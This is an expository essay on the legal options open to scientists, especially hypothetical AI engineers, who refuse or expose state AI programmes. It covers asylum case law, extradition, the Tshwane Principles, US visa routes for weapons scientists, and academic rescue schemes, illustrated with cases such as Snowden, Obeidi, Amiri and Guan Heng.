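### Scientists who complain only to their managers

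Whether an engineer has expressed a political opinion can also depend on whom he tells. Shkelqim Haxhiu was an Albanian colonel whose duties included rooting out corruption in military recruitment. He stopped officials from pocketing the fees that Albanians may pay to avoid military service. He also wrote to the defence minister to expose a plan to sell a military building worth about $1 million for $20,000. The ministry fired him in 2001. He offered his story to a newspaper editor and a radio journalist but withdrew the offer after threats, before either had used it. Strangers later beat his son and told him to make his father keep quiet.

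The immigration judge held that Haxhiu had only been doing his job. In *Haxhiu v. Mukasey* (2008), the Seventh Circuit agreed that this would not be enough for asylum but found that he had done more. The court, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, requires a whistleblower to have sought a political result outside both his official duties and the chain of command. Haxhiu had done so by approaching the press, and the threats he received specifically mentioned it. The same court was blunter in *Musabelliu v. Gonzales* (2006, reproduced by Justia), writing that "[a]sylum is not a form of unemployment compensation" in the case of an officer who reported corruption to his superiors and eventually lost his post.

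A scientist who objects only through internal channels may therefore have a weaker claim than one who goes to a newspaper, yet most codes of conduct tell employees to complain internally first. The rule is hardest on people whose job is to find faults. If a laboratory employs an engineer to test a surveillance model and he reports that it flags innocent people, he has done what his contract requires. A concurring judge in an earlier Seventh Circuit case argued that performing a public duty can sometimes carry "an obvious political implication that invites persecution". Grava's job had also involved catching smugglers, but the Ninth Circuit did not count that against his claim. An engineer who can choose where in the United States to live would therefore have a stronger claim in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, than in Chicago, which is in the Seventh.

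Other countries have not drawn the line so sharply. In 2000 Canada's Federal Court of Appeal accepted that a Ukrainian businessman had expressed a political opinion by filing a formal complaint about corrupt officials. In *Asylum, whistleblowing, and political persecution*, Ingham, Zaq and Ricca-Richardson describe British case law on whistleblowers as underdeveloped. But British courts, like UNHCR, read political opinion broadly. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding in a Lithuanian case that even a man defending his own money through the courts may be expressing a political opinion, if his opponents have corrupt links to the state and see his conduct as political resistance. That ruling could help an engineer who complained only to his director.

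### When prosecution becomes persecution

UNHCR's handbook distinguishes prosecution for an opinion from prosecution for an act motivated by one. If the act is an offence under the general law, and the likely punishment is in line with that law, fear of prosecution does not by itself make a person a refugee. A law against disclosing state secrets is an example of such a law. Alicia Triche, an immigration lawyer writing in The Federal Lawyer (2013), reports that the refugee-law scholar Geoff Gilbert put Edward Snowden firmly among those facing prosecution under such a law. She notes that decision-makers sometimes treat the enforcement of a law as persecution, though in the United States they usually do so when they consider the law itself unjust.

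A whistleblower has to show that his government would apply a secrecy law to him abusively, because it is hard to argue that such laws are unjust in general. The length of the sentence is the easiest thing to prove, and EU law counts disproportionate or discriminatory punishment as a form of persecution. Under China's criminal law, passing state secrets to someone abroad normally carries five to ten years in prison, but it can bring a life sentence in especially serious cases and death in the gravest. The main British offence for officials who leak, under the Official Secrets Act 1989, carries at most two years.

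He can also argue that the court at home would not let him claim that the public needed to know. This argument is weak on its own, because Britain's 1989 Act has no public-interest defence either, as the House of Lords confirmed in 2002, and a British official could hardly treat the lack of one as persecution. The argument is stronger if he also faces a severe sentence, because a judge who can't consider why the engineer spoke has less reason to be lenient.

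Scientists have a stronger case for asylum if they would face an unfair trial at home. EU law covers people who face disproportionate punishment because they have no access to a proper legal remedy. Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets behind closed doors, and investigators can keep suspects in national-security cases from seeing a lawyer. A European official might therefore accept a claim from a Chinese engineer and reject one from an American who leaked nearly the same information.

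Selective prosecution is the best sign of a political motive, though it is hard to document from abroad. If officials brief a state newspaper on a targeting system's accuracy and nobody investigates them, but the police charge an engineer who told a foreign newspaper about its errors, the police seem to be punishing the criticism more than the disclosure. The engineer should keep the favourable articles as evidence. The same reasoning applies if the authorities suddenly accuse him of tax fraud.

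Even if a scientist shows persecution, officials may ask whether he committed a "serious non-political crime", another ground in the exclusion clause. Copying files without permission to expose abuses probably isn't such a crime, but selling them might be.

### Extradition

A government that wants a whistleblower back can ask the host country to extradite him. Most extradition treaties let the host refuse if the offence is political. Lawyers traditionally count treason, sedition and espionage as purely political offences because they are aimed at the state. Ordinary crimes with a political purpose are harder to classify, and courts usually ask how closely the crime was connected to that purpose.

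In 1998 a Paris court used this exception to protect David Shayler, a former officer of the British security service MI5 who had given secrets to a newspaper. Shayler went home voluntarily in 2000, and an English court later sentenced him to six months in prison. Governments can try to avoid the exception by adding ordinary charges such as theft or computer misuse. Britain left the exception out of its Extradition Act in 2003. A British judge must still refuse extradition if the real purpose of the request is to punish someone for his political opinions, but the engineer would have to prove that purpose.

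Asylum offers more protection. As Ingham and colleagues explain, Britain can't lawfully extradite a recognised refugee to his own country, nor extradite anyone while his asylum claim is pending. Extradition hearings are public and the requesting state takes part, so colleagues with relatives at home may not dare to testify. By contrast, the Home Secretary isn't allowed to tell the requesting state that someone has claimed asylum, and a tribunal can hear an asylum appeal in private. An asylum seeker can also rely on what has happened since he left, whereas the bars to extradition mostly concern the state's motives when it made the request.

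Refugee status only protects people against their own government. Julian Assange was Australian, so he could not claim it based on the danger he faced in the United States. He spent five years in a London prison fighting extradition on 17 espionage charges and one of computer misuse, then pleaded guilty to a single charge in 2024 and flew home. A foreign journalist who publishes an engineer's evidence could face the same difficulty.

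European states have another reason not to send people to China. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that extraditing a man wanted for telephone fraud would expose him to a real risk of ill-treatment in Chinese detention. The court based its ruling on general conditions there, so an engineer could rely on it without showing that anyone had singled him out.

### Edward Snowden's search for asylum

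Edward Snowden flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong in May 2013, met journalists there and revealed his identity on 9 June. American prosecutors charged him with theft of government property and two offences of communicating secret information, each carrying up to ten years in prison. The United States asked Hong Kong to arrest him, but the authorities there said the paperwork was incomplete and let him board a flight to Moscow on 23 June. He had planned to continue to Latin America, but without a valid passport he got no further than the airport's transit area.

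From there Snowden asked about twenty countries for asylum. Several, including Austria, Finland and Norway, replied that he would have to apply on their territory, which he could not reach. President Putin said Snowden could stay in Russia if he stopped harming American interests, and Snowden withdrew his application there. On 2 July the Bolivian president's plane, flying home from Moscow, had to land in Vienna after several European countries reportedly closed their airspace to it, suspecting that Snowden was aboard. Bolivia, Nicaragua and Venezuela then offered to take him, but the diversion had shown how risky the journey would be.

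Snowden applied to Russia again in mid-July and received one year's asylum on 1 August. Russia later gave him residence permits, then permanent residence in 2020 and citizenship in 2022.

No independent court ever ruled on whether Edward Snowden was a refugee. Triche had little doubt that he had expressed a political opinion, but she thought it would be hard to show that the United States was prosecuting him because of it and that the punishment would be disproportionate or otherwise amount to persecution. The American attorney general had weakened the claim of persecution in July 2013 by promising Russia that prosecutors would not seek the death penalty and that nobody would torture him. In 2020 an American appeals court found that the mass collection of telephone records, which Snowden had exposed, was unlawful. The ruling supports his reasons for speaking out but gives him no defence to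 the charges.

Connon (2017), in *Are Intelligence-Community Leakers Internationally Protected Whistleblowers or Simply “Whistling in the Dark”?*, concludes that intelligence leakers may qualify as refugees but that the law treats them inconsistently. Snowden's more immediate problem was that the governments that might have examined his claim fairly would not do so while he was in Moscow. An AI engineer should therefore be in the country where he wants asylum, not just outside his own, before a journalist publishes his evidence.

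### The Council of Europe's resolutions

Snowden's case prompted the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, to call for asylum for whistleblowers. In Resolution 2060, *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers* (2015), the Assembly regretted that whistleblower laws generally exclude disclosures about national security. It held that any member state should give asylum to whistleblowers persecuted at home, including employees of private contractors, if their disclosures met accepted standards. It also asked the United States to let Snowden return without facing a prosecution that ruled out a public-interest defence.

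However, the Assembly asked governments to grant asylum only "as far as possible under national law". A state whose law has no provision for whistleblowers could therefore do nothing and still claim to have complied. Later in 2015 the European Parliament voted 285 to 281 to ask EU states to protect Snowden, but none did.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe tried again in Resolution 2300, *Improving the protection of whistle-blowers all over Europe* (2019). This time it proposed a right of asylum for whistleblowers, who in exceptional cases could apply from wherever they were staying abroad. That would have let Snowden apply to Norway from the Moscow airport. Officials would also consider how well the law in an applicant's home country protects whistleblowers, which would favour an engineer from China over one from France.

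The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, and no member state appears to have created such a right. Sylvain Waserman, the French politician who drafted the 2019 report, later sponsored France's 2022 whistleblower law, which offers no asylum and does not protect people who disclose defence secrets. However, the French constitution promises asylum to anyone persecuted for "action in favour of freedom", and this older rule might suit an engineer better than the Refugee Convention does.

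### The Tshwane test for justified disclosure

The standards that the Assembly accepts include the Tshwane Principles on national security and the right to information, which civil-society groups and legal experts published in June 2013, within days of Snowden's first revelations. The principles cover public employees and contractors who disclose wrongdoing such as crimes, human rights violations and dangers to public safety. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information tends to show such wrongdoing, but their motive is irrelevant.

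Telling the public is justified only in certain circumstances. The whistleblower must normally have reported the matter internally or to an independent oversight body first, without getting an effective investigation or a reasonable outcome. He may go straight to the public if:

- no suitable body exists;
- he reasonably believes that an internal report would carry a significant risk of retaliation, destroyed evidence or interference with witnesses; or
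- there is a serious and imminent danger to people's lives, health or safety, or to the environment.

In every case, the scientist must disclose no more than is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing, and must reasonably believe that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm. A scientist who does not meet both conditions should still be able to raise a public-interest defence if prosecuted.

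No country is known to have adopted the whole test. Canada comes fairly close, with a public-interest defence for people permanently bound to secrecy, but it introduced that defence in 2001, long before the Tshwane Principles. If an asylum seeker's disclosure satisfies the test and his government wants to jail him for twenty years, he can still cite the test as credible evidence that the punishment is disproportionate.

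### Guan Heng

An asylum claim is much simpler when it doesn't involve state secrets, as in the case of Guan Heng, who filmed detention sites in Xinjiang. Lu (2025), in *Man who filmed Uyghur concentration camps now fights for his own freedom*, recounts that Guan read a BuzzFeed News investigation based on satellite images, rented a camcorder with a long zoom and spent three days in October 2020 driving to the places marked in the investigation. He filmed from outside, in one case from a hillside. He left China in July 2021, flew to Ecuador and then the Bahamas, and crossed to Florida alone in an inflatable boat, which took almost 23 hours. He had scheduled the video to appear online in case he drowned.

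In January 2022, according to Guan and his mother, state security officers questioned relatives across his family. Police interrogated his father from noon until nine in the evening. At the asylum hearing four years later, the judge cited the questioning as a reason to believe that Guan would face retaliation, the Associated Press reported. The judge also asked whether Guan had made the video to get asylum, and he replied that he had sympathised with the Uyghurs. According to NextShark's *Chinese whistleblower granted asylum after exposing Xinjiang abuses*, the judge also relied on the State Department's finding of genocide in Xinjiang and on a letter from the department about Guan's work. Few engineers could expect the host government to confirm what they had revealed, especially about a program that it had not already condemned.

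Guan nearly lost his protection for reasons unrelated to his claim. The immigration officers who arrested him had come for his roommates, and by Guan's account they cared only about how he had entered the country. The Department of Homeland Security said they had come across him while helping the FBI with a search warrant, according to CPJ's *Chinese citizen journalist seeking asylum in U.S. could faces deportation* (2025). After winning his case, he stayed in custody for almost a week because the government had reserved the right to appeal. He was released on 3 February 2026, and Newsday reported the next day that the department had not said whether it would appeal. The Freedom of the Press Foundation credited public pressure for the outcome in *Whistleblower who exposed Uyghur camps granted asylum* (2026).

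Other people in his position have waited longer. Wu Shaoping, a Chinese human rights lawyer, applied for asylum in 2020 and was in immigration detention in July 2026 with his claim still undecided (Samson, 2026, *He fled China’s crackdown on lawyers for America’s rule of law*). Celestin Dima, an African asylum seeker, came within hours of deportation to a country where he had never lived, but won asylum after more than two years in custody (Markovich, 2026, *Asylum win caps immigrant’s two-year detention as courts weigh third-country deportations*). An engineer with a valid visa would be safer than Guan was, and should apply before the visa expires.

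### Whom the engineer tells, and how much

Suppose the whistleblower has found that his laboratory's model is used to send people to detention camps, and that the laboratory's own tests show the model's scores are unreliable. If he tells only his director and loses his job, his asylum claim will probably fail anywhere, because dismissal alone is rarely persecution. If the director reports him to state security as an enemy and the police detain him, he has a reasonable claim in Europe and in the western United States. In Chicago he might still lose because he stayed within the chain of command.

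A scientist who writes to a UN body or a human rights organisation has gone outside that chain. In *N-M-*, the Board accepted that exposing corruption to higher authorities, the media or independent watchdogs could express a political opinion. Going to a journalist is the clearest way to do this, and Cao's case shows that the scientist's claim doesn't depend on whether the evidence reaches the journalist. But contacting a journalist or one of these bodies exposes him to a charge of passing secrets abroad, and he then has to show that the prosecution would be abusive.

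A scientist who gives evidence of a program to a foreign intelligence service would hurt his chances of asylum on ordinary grounds. Every government punishes that as spying, and the test in the Tshwane Principles covers disclosures to the public or to oversight bodies, not to a rival state. The rival state might well shelter him anyway, but as a reward for the evidence rather than on ordinary asylum grounds.

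The amount a scientist discloses matters most when officials judge the punishment. If he hands over twenty pages of test results and the police orders that relied on them, a ten-year sentence looks disproportionate. If he copies the whole system, including the trained model and the names of his colleagues, another government could build its own version and some of those colleagues might come to harm. Ten years would then look more like an ordinary penalty, and the host country might question whom he was working for.

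A written complaint to his managers before he goes public would help a scientist with both the Tshwane test and his asylum claim, by showing that he held his opinion before he needed a visa. In a police state, it would also alert the people who can take away his passport. The Tshwane Principles excuse him from complaining first if he reasonably expects retaliation, so he can leave without complaining and explain why once he is abroad.

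## Visas and salaries offered to weapons scientists

Asylum officials consider whether a scientist is in danger, while governments that recruit scientists from a hostile state's weapons program mostly consider what they know or how much their departure would harm the program. Since the end of the Cold War, the United States has offered such scientists visas, money and new identities, and has paid others to do civilian research in their own countries. These schemes are the closest to protection designed for people like the two engineers, though none required a scientist to have refused or exposed anything on grounds of conscience.

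### Interviews with Iraqi scientists

In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave Iraq a final chance to prove that it had abandoned its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear sites, and a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix inspected the rest. In the 1990s, inspectors had often had to question scientists in front of Iraqi officials. The Council's Resolution 1441 was supposed to end this by letting inspectors interview anyone privately, inside or outside Iraq, and help them and their relatives travel abroad (CBS News, *Text Of U.N. Iraq Resolution*).

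About 18,000 scientists, engineers and technicians had worked on Iraq's weapons programs, and American officials thought that about 500 of them might have significant information. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*, Washington gave the inspectors 80 to 100 names and promised permanent resettlement to any scientists who provided information. It wanted Blix to begin by inviting about two dozen of them to Cyprus in January 2003.

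Iraq had agreed by the end of December that scientists could leave if they chose to, but none did. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, found that neither group of inspectors had interviewed anyone abroad. On 7 March, Blix was still planning to request such interviews. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion.

Private interviews inside Iraq were also rare. The first 11 people whom Blix's commission approached would speak only in front of an Iraqi official or at the government's monitoring directorate, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003). By 7 March, the commission had asked 38 people and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week (Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). In the end, it held 14 of the 54 interviews it had requested,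 according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA had more success, with over nine private interviews in February alone, but some took place with a tape recorder in the room.

Fear probably explains most of the refusals. Senator Patrick Leahy told the Senate that many people believed the scientists would face execution if they helped the inspectors (Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003)). American officials said that Blix hesitated to take scientists abroad partly out of concern for their extended families. Blix also complained that Washington wanted him to run a "defection agency", which the UN lacked the experience and the power to do, since only states can grant asylum.

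The offer was also very public, so a scientist who accepted an invitation to Cyprus would have alerted his government, before he or his relatives were safe, that he might have something to reveal. Proposals for AI treaties include similar interviews, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends holding them in neutral places with guarantees of safety.

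Some scientists may have stayed silent because they had nothing new to tell. After the war, American investigators found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program or produced chemical or biological agents for military weapons after 1991. The lack of defectors is therefore weaker evidence against offers of refuge than it first appears. Charles Duelfer, deputy head of the UN inspections in the 1990s, said his inspectors could have quickly accounted for Iraq's weapons if they had had "100 green cards" to hand out, but nobody has tested this claim.

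### The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act

Senators Joseph Biden and Arlen Specter introduced a bill in October 2002 to provide those green cards. Five arms-control experts wrote to senators in support of it, arguing that asylum would encourage scientists to be candid. They also argued that resettling "even a few dozen nuclear scientists" would devastate Iraq's ability to rebuild its nuclear program (Institute for Science and International Security (2002)), a benefit that would not require the scientists to disclose anything.

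The Senate passed the bill in 2002, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. Biden introduced it again in January 2003. The Senate approved it unanimously on 20 March, a day after the war began, according to Agres in *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists*. Four days later it went to the House Judiciary Committee, and it never became law. By then the inspectors it was supposed to help had left Iraq. Biden still thought the visas could help find hidden weapons and stop Iraqi experts from selling their knowledge to other governments or terrorists.

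The version of the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* that the U.S. Senate passed shows what a government may expect in return for this kind of visa. It would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. Each had to have "critical and reliable information", be willing to give it to the United States, and be in danger, or about to be, because they had provided it. The attorney general would decide who met these conditions, and no court could review the decision.

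Scientists would have had to tell the US government everything they knew about the weapons programs, keep it informed of their whereabouts and activities, and obey any other condition the attorney general imposed. Until they became permanent residents, they would also have had to give up most of their rights to contest deportation, though they could still have argued that they would face persecution or torture if sent home. Permanent residence would again have depended on the attorney general's discretion.

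The bill was much more generous to families than most refugee systems. Its limit of 500 applied only to the scientists, who could also have brought spouses, parents, married or unmarried children, and other relatives whom the attorney general approved. If the bill had become law in time, it would have addressed the fear for extended families that made Blix hesitate, as long as Iraq let those relatives leave.

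### Mahdi Obeidi

One Iraqi scientist did trade information for refuge, but only after the government he feared had fallen. Mahdi Obeidi had led Iraq's effort to enrich uranium with centrifuges until 1991. He then buried the designs and several key components in his garden. He revealed none of this to IAEA inspectors, who interviewed him as late as 2002 (CIA (2003)). According to the CIA's review of his memoir, *The Bomb In My Garden*, he felt secure enough to speak only when allied troops occupied Baghdad.

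Obeidi used a satellite phone to contact David Albright, a former inspector in Washington, who helped him trade what he had buried in his garden for sanctuary. In August 2003 the CIA flew him and eight relatives to the United States and housed them in three adjoining apartments in Virginia. More than a year later, he was still the only Iraqi weapons scientist known to have reached the United States this way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq’s ‘Nuclear Mastermind’ Tells Tale of Ambition, Deceit*. He was living on money he had brought from Iraq while he looked for a job.

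He may have nearly lost the deal. American troops briefly arrested him, and Talking Points Memo, a political news site, reported that US officials then kept him in Kuwait because he would not confirm that Iraq had active weapons programs. If the report is right, the officials withheld refuge from him for telling the truth, since the later investigation found no such programs.

A host country that gives visas in exchange for information gives applicants a reason to exaggerate, and one that already believes a program is dangerous may not check their claims carefully. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used his story to argue for war at the Security Council in February 2003, but inspectors found no such laboratories. In 2011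 the engineer admitted that he had made it up. An AI engineer who honestly reports that her government's targeting system barely works could get a worse offer than a colleague who claims it is years ahead.

### American visas for scientists and informants

The Bush administration had not been keen on the Iraqi bill because, an official said, it already had several legal ways to give scientists permanent residence. The table compares the bill with three existing or earlier routes. The four differ in what the scientist must offer and in whether relatives count toward the limit on places.

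| Route | Maximum number | What the scientist offers | Do relatives count towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Scientists Immigration Act (1992) | 750, later 950 | Expertise | No |
| S visa (1994) | 200 a year for crime, 50 for terrorism | Information for an investigation or trial | No |
| CIA resettlement quota (1949) | 100 a year | Value to intelligence or national security | Yes |
| Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act (never law) | 500 in total | Everything they know about the program | No |

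Congress passed the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act because it feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. Foreigners with exceptional ability in the sciences normally needed an American employer to sponsor them for permanent residence. The Act removed that requirement for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced defence work. Applicants didn't have to reveal secrets or show that they were in danger. The program lapsed after four years. Congress revived it in 2002 with 200 additional places, and it ended permanently in 2006.

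Only an American law-enforcement agency can request an S visa for an informant or witness, and it must show that it needs the person for a criminal investigation or prosecution. For the terrorism category, the informant must also be in danger and qualify for a US government reward. The visa lasts up to three years, and an informant whose help proves valuable can then become a permanent resident. The Iraqi bill borrowed several of the S visa's conditions, including regular reports to the attorney general and the waiver of rights against deportation. Agencies usually sponsor far fewer people than the limits allow, and they have hardly used the terrorism category.

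Beri and Baker want S visas for foreign AI whistleblowers, who could, for example, report breaches of American export controls. Such reports fit the existing law because smuggling controlled chips is a crime in the United States. The law would be a poor fit for a whistleblower who reveals that his own government uses AI to decide whom to detain, since American prosecutors may have no case to bring. Congress would probably have to add a category for him.

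The CIA's quota is the most flexible of these routes. The agency's director and the officials responsible for immigration can grant permanent residence to someone the law would otherwise exclude, if this serves national security or the agency's intelligence work. That could include an engineer whom the exclusion clause would bar from refugee status. But relatives count towards the annual limit of 100, so Obeidi's group of nine would have used almost a tenth of a year's places. If every scientist brought a group that size, the quota would have room for only 11 scientists a year, across all countries and kinds of program.

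### Paying scientists to do civilian work at home

A government worried about where weapons scientists will go next can also pay them to stay where they are. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. Scientists from Soviet weapons institutes proposed civilian projects, usually with a foreign partner, and foreign governments chose which ones to fund. The centre paid scientists directly and free of tax, so that their institutes couldn't keep the money. By its own count, it supported more than 70,000 scientists and technicians over two decades. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

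Evidence on whether such grants work is encouraging but limited. In 2005 the political scientists Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But scientists who would consider such a job may never take one, and those who win foreign grants may have better prospects at home even without them.

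The US Government Accountability Office was more critical of a similar program run by the Department of Energy. In 2007 it examined payments on 97 projects to about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine told its auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Foreign grants may therefore have helped sustain some weapons institutes, which a scientist who resigns in protest would not want.

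After the invasion of Iraq, the US State Department set aside at least $22 million to employ Iraqi weapons scientists on peaceful research (Jaffe, in *US sponsors Iraqi scientists*). By October 2004, two State Department programs in Baghdad employed about 70 of the 500 scientists whom American officials considered most important. Of the rest, up to eight were in custody, some were teaching, working in industry or ministries, or living in other Arab countries, and many had disappeared. Jaffe mentions reports that some had crossed into Iran. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that American officials had intercepted Iranian job offers to several nuclear and missile scientists but knew of nobody who had accepted.

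Paying scientists at home spares them the dangers of exile and lets them stay with their families, but it requires the home government's consent. Russia agreed to the centre in Moscow because it couldn't pay its scientists, and Iraq was under occupation. A government expanding its AI program has no reason to let foreigners pay engineers to leave it, and an engineer who secretly accepted the money might be charged with working for a foreign power. A salary scheme for AI staff would make sense mainly after a government had agreed to close a program, when engineers who had refused to work on it and colleagues who had stayed would all need other work.

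### Shahram Amiri

Shahram Amiri, an Iranian specialist in measuring radiation, still wasn't safe after he got money, a new identity and a home in the United States. He disappeared in 2009 after saying he was going on a pilgrimage to Mecca. In the American account, he had already been giving the CIA information from inside Iran, and the agency offered to get him out and give him $5 million because it decided he was increasingly likely to be caught. He believed his estranged wife would never leave Iran, so he went without her and their young son (Snopes (2016), quoting a newspaper report).

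The CIA settled Amiri near Tucson, Arizona, but he missed his son and began to call home. Unnamed American officials said that Iranian intelligence agents answered one of the calls and threatened to kill the boy unless Amiri made a video saying that the United States had abducted him. He made the video. In July 2010 he returned to Iran, where he insisted that he had been kidnapped and that nobody had pressured his family, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri arrives home. What next?*.

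He couldn't have spoken freely in Tehran, so his denial proves little, but the American account also comes largely from anonymous officials with an interest in the story. Iran's later treatment of him makes the abduction story hard to believe. The authorities welcomed him as a hero, then jailed him within months (Northern Public Radio, 2016). In August 2016 Iran announced that it had executed him for spying for the United States (Fortune, *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S*, 2016).

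American officials said that Amiri didn't have to repay the $5 million but might be unable to reach it from Iran (Federal News Network's *U.S. paid Iranian nuclear scientist $5 million for aid to CIA* (2010)). The United States had received the information it paid for, but it had failed to protect him. "We have his information, and the Iranians have him," said one official, whose remark Arab News repeated.

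Amiri's case is a real example of the problem in the earlier hypothetical, where the engineer's departure moved the danger from her to her relatives. A host may not be able to prevent this if a wife refuses to leave or a government won't let a child go, but it can at least warn the scientist before he travels that the separation may be permanent. Iran may also have used Amiri's family to bring him home because that was easier than pursuing him abroad. Iraq had done something similar with a more senior defector, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who fled in 1995 and gave inspectors a great deal of information about Iraq's weapons programs. The regime lured him back and killed him.

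The CIA appears to have taken scientists' families more seriously in other cases. Golden, a journalist at ProPublica, describes a secret CIA program to persuade Iran's leading nuclear scientists to defect. The agency paid front men $500,000 to $2 million at a time to sponsor real-looking conferences at foreign institutes, so that its officers could approach a scientist away from his guards. If he agreed to leave, the agency tried to bring his wife and children too and paid for the children's education. A former officer told Golden that enough scientists defected, through conferences and other routes, to hinder Iran's nuclear program. The number of defectors and the length of the delay are not public.

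The conferences harmed scientists who never dealt with the CIA. A government that knows its rivals use academic meetings to recruit defectors has a good reason to send guards with its scientists, hold their passports and keep their families at home. An AI engineer who hopes to leave her country by attending an ordinary conference has to get past those precautions, even if no intelligence service is interested in her.

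### What the two engineers could trade

An engineer's evidence of his government's program may be worth most to a foreign government before he publishes it, because once a newspaper prints the documents, an intelligence service can read them for free. The service may also prefer him to stay in the laboratory and keep passing on information, as Amiri reportedly did, until the danger becomes too great. A whistleblower who wants the public to know about a detention system would then have to choose between telling people soon and helping a foreign government in return for a safe way out. Helping the foreign government would also expose him to a charge of spying.

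An engineer who refuses to work on a state AI program but does not expose it would fail most of these tests. Under a law like the Iraqi bill, she would have to disclose everything she knew about the laboratory, which she has decided not to do. She would also have to be in danger because she had talked. Because such a visa would require informing, her government could reasonably suspect anyone who received one of having talked.

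The Soviet Act and the conferences aimed at Iranian scientists were mainly meant to keep scientists out of weapons programs. A scientist who has resigned from a state AI program is already out, so a rival government gains little by paying her to stay away, unless her own government is likely to force her back or a third country wants to hire her. She would have more bargaining power if she negotiated before refusing, while her employer still depended on her, but that would reward her for continuing work she thinks is wrong.

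A visa modelled on the 1992 Act would best suit a scientist who wants to leave a state AI program. She would have to prove her skills, but she wouldn't have to hand over secrets or show that she had been persecuted. Her husband and children wouldn't count toward the limit on places for scientists, and she could leave before she had refused anything. But a host country that created such a visa to weaken a rival's AI program would still prefer a chief designer with no objection to the work to a junior engineer who had resigned on principle.

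## Rescue posts and campaigns by the scientific community

Since 1933, universities have offered scholars in danger rescue posts, which are temporary, funded positions abroad. Universities don't need a scientist's secrets in order to help, so a junior engineer can apply on the same terms as a chief designer. But academics created these posts for other academics, and both the engineer and the designer have spent years on work they can't publish.

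After the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish academics and political opponents in 1933, William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, and other British scholars founded the Academic Assistance Council. It paid refugees £182 a year if single and £250 if married while they worked at a university and looked for a permanent post. Most later schemes work in much the same way. The council still operates as Cara, the Council for At-Risk Academics.

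### From application to placement

Applicants for rescue posts have to show that they are scholars and that they are in danger. The Scholar Rescue Fund of the Institute of International Education (IIE) in New York asks for a doctorate or equivalent, a record of scholarly output, and a direct or imminent risk at home, according to ACA, an association of European agencies for academic exchange. The fund doesn't take students, and it typically can't consider people who have lived outside their own country for more than two years or who have permanent status in a safe country (New University in Exile Consortium's *IIE Scholar Rescue Fund Fellowships for Threatened Scholars*). EURAXESS Bulgaria, part of a European information service for researchers, warns that suspected AI-generated language counts against applicants, so applicants are better off writing the forms themselves.

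Evidence of danger can include a warrant, a dismissal letter, threatening messages or statements from colleagues. Germany's Philipp Schwartz Initiative accepts a residence permit connected with an asylum claim, or an assessment by an organisation such as Cara. Harvard also accepts nominations from anyone who knows of a suitable scholar, including people outside the university (Harvard Scholars at Risk's *Nominate a Candidate or Apply for a Scholars at Risk Fellowship*).

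Next she needs a host, which Scholars at Risk, a network of more than 600 institutions in 52 countries, looks for among its members. A notice passed on by EURAXESS Bulgaria listed the fields and countries of some of the people still waiting, including a computer scientist from Sudan. In other schemes, the university applies on the scholar's behalf. The call for the European Union's pilot scheme, Supporting At-risk researchers with Fellowships in Europe (SAFE), allowed each institution one application for one researcher, so a university that nominated an AI engineer could not nominate anyone else.

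| Scheme | Run from | Who applies | Usual length of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars at Risk | New York | The scholar | Often a year |
| IIE Scholar Rescue Fund | New York | The scholar | One year, renewable for a second |
| Cara | London | The scholar | Up to two years |
| PAUSE | Paris | The host | One year, renewable |
| Philipp Schwartz Initiative | Bonn | The host | Two years, sometimes three |
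| SAFE | Several EU countries | The host | Up to two years |

Once a host has agreed, the scholar applies for a visa, usually the ordinary kind for visiting researchers. The networks can write letters and pay fees, but the consulate decides. A visa doesn't lift an exit ban, and a university's offer doesn't help much if the host country bars citizens of the scholar's country. In June 2025 the United States suspended entry for most citizens of twelve countries, including Iran, Sudan, Afghanistan and Myanmar. Scholars from all four seek help from the networks.

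### The odds of getting a post, and the cost

SAFE has published the most complete figures. It chose 56 fellows from 359 applicants, or 16%, according to Campus France's *56 At-Risk Researchers Selected for Support Through the SAFE Fellowship initiative* (2025). Researchers outside the EU were nearly three times as likely to be chosen as those already inside it. SAFE received 88 applications for the first group and 271 for the second. UKRO's *SAFE project to award 56 fellowships to researchers at risk* reports that 27 fellowships went to the first group and 29 to the second, which works out at 31% and 11%.

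These rates make the scheme look more successful than it was, because they count only people who had already found a host. When SAFE offered to introduce researchers to institutions, 226 researchers and 61 institutions signed up, resulting in 53 pairs. An engineer still in her home country would have been in the group with the better odds, but she would have had to correspond with a foreign university for weeks while the police might have been reading her messages.

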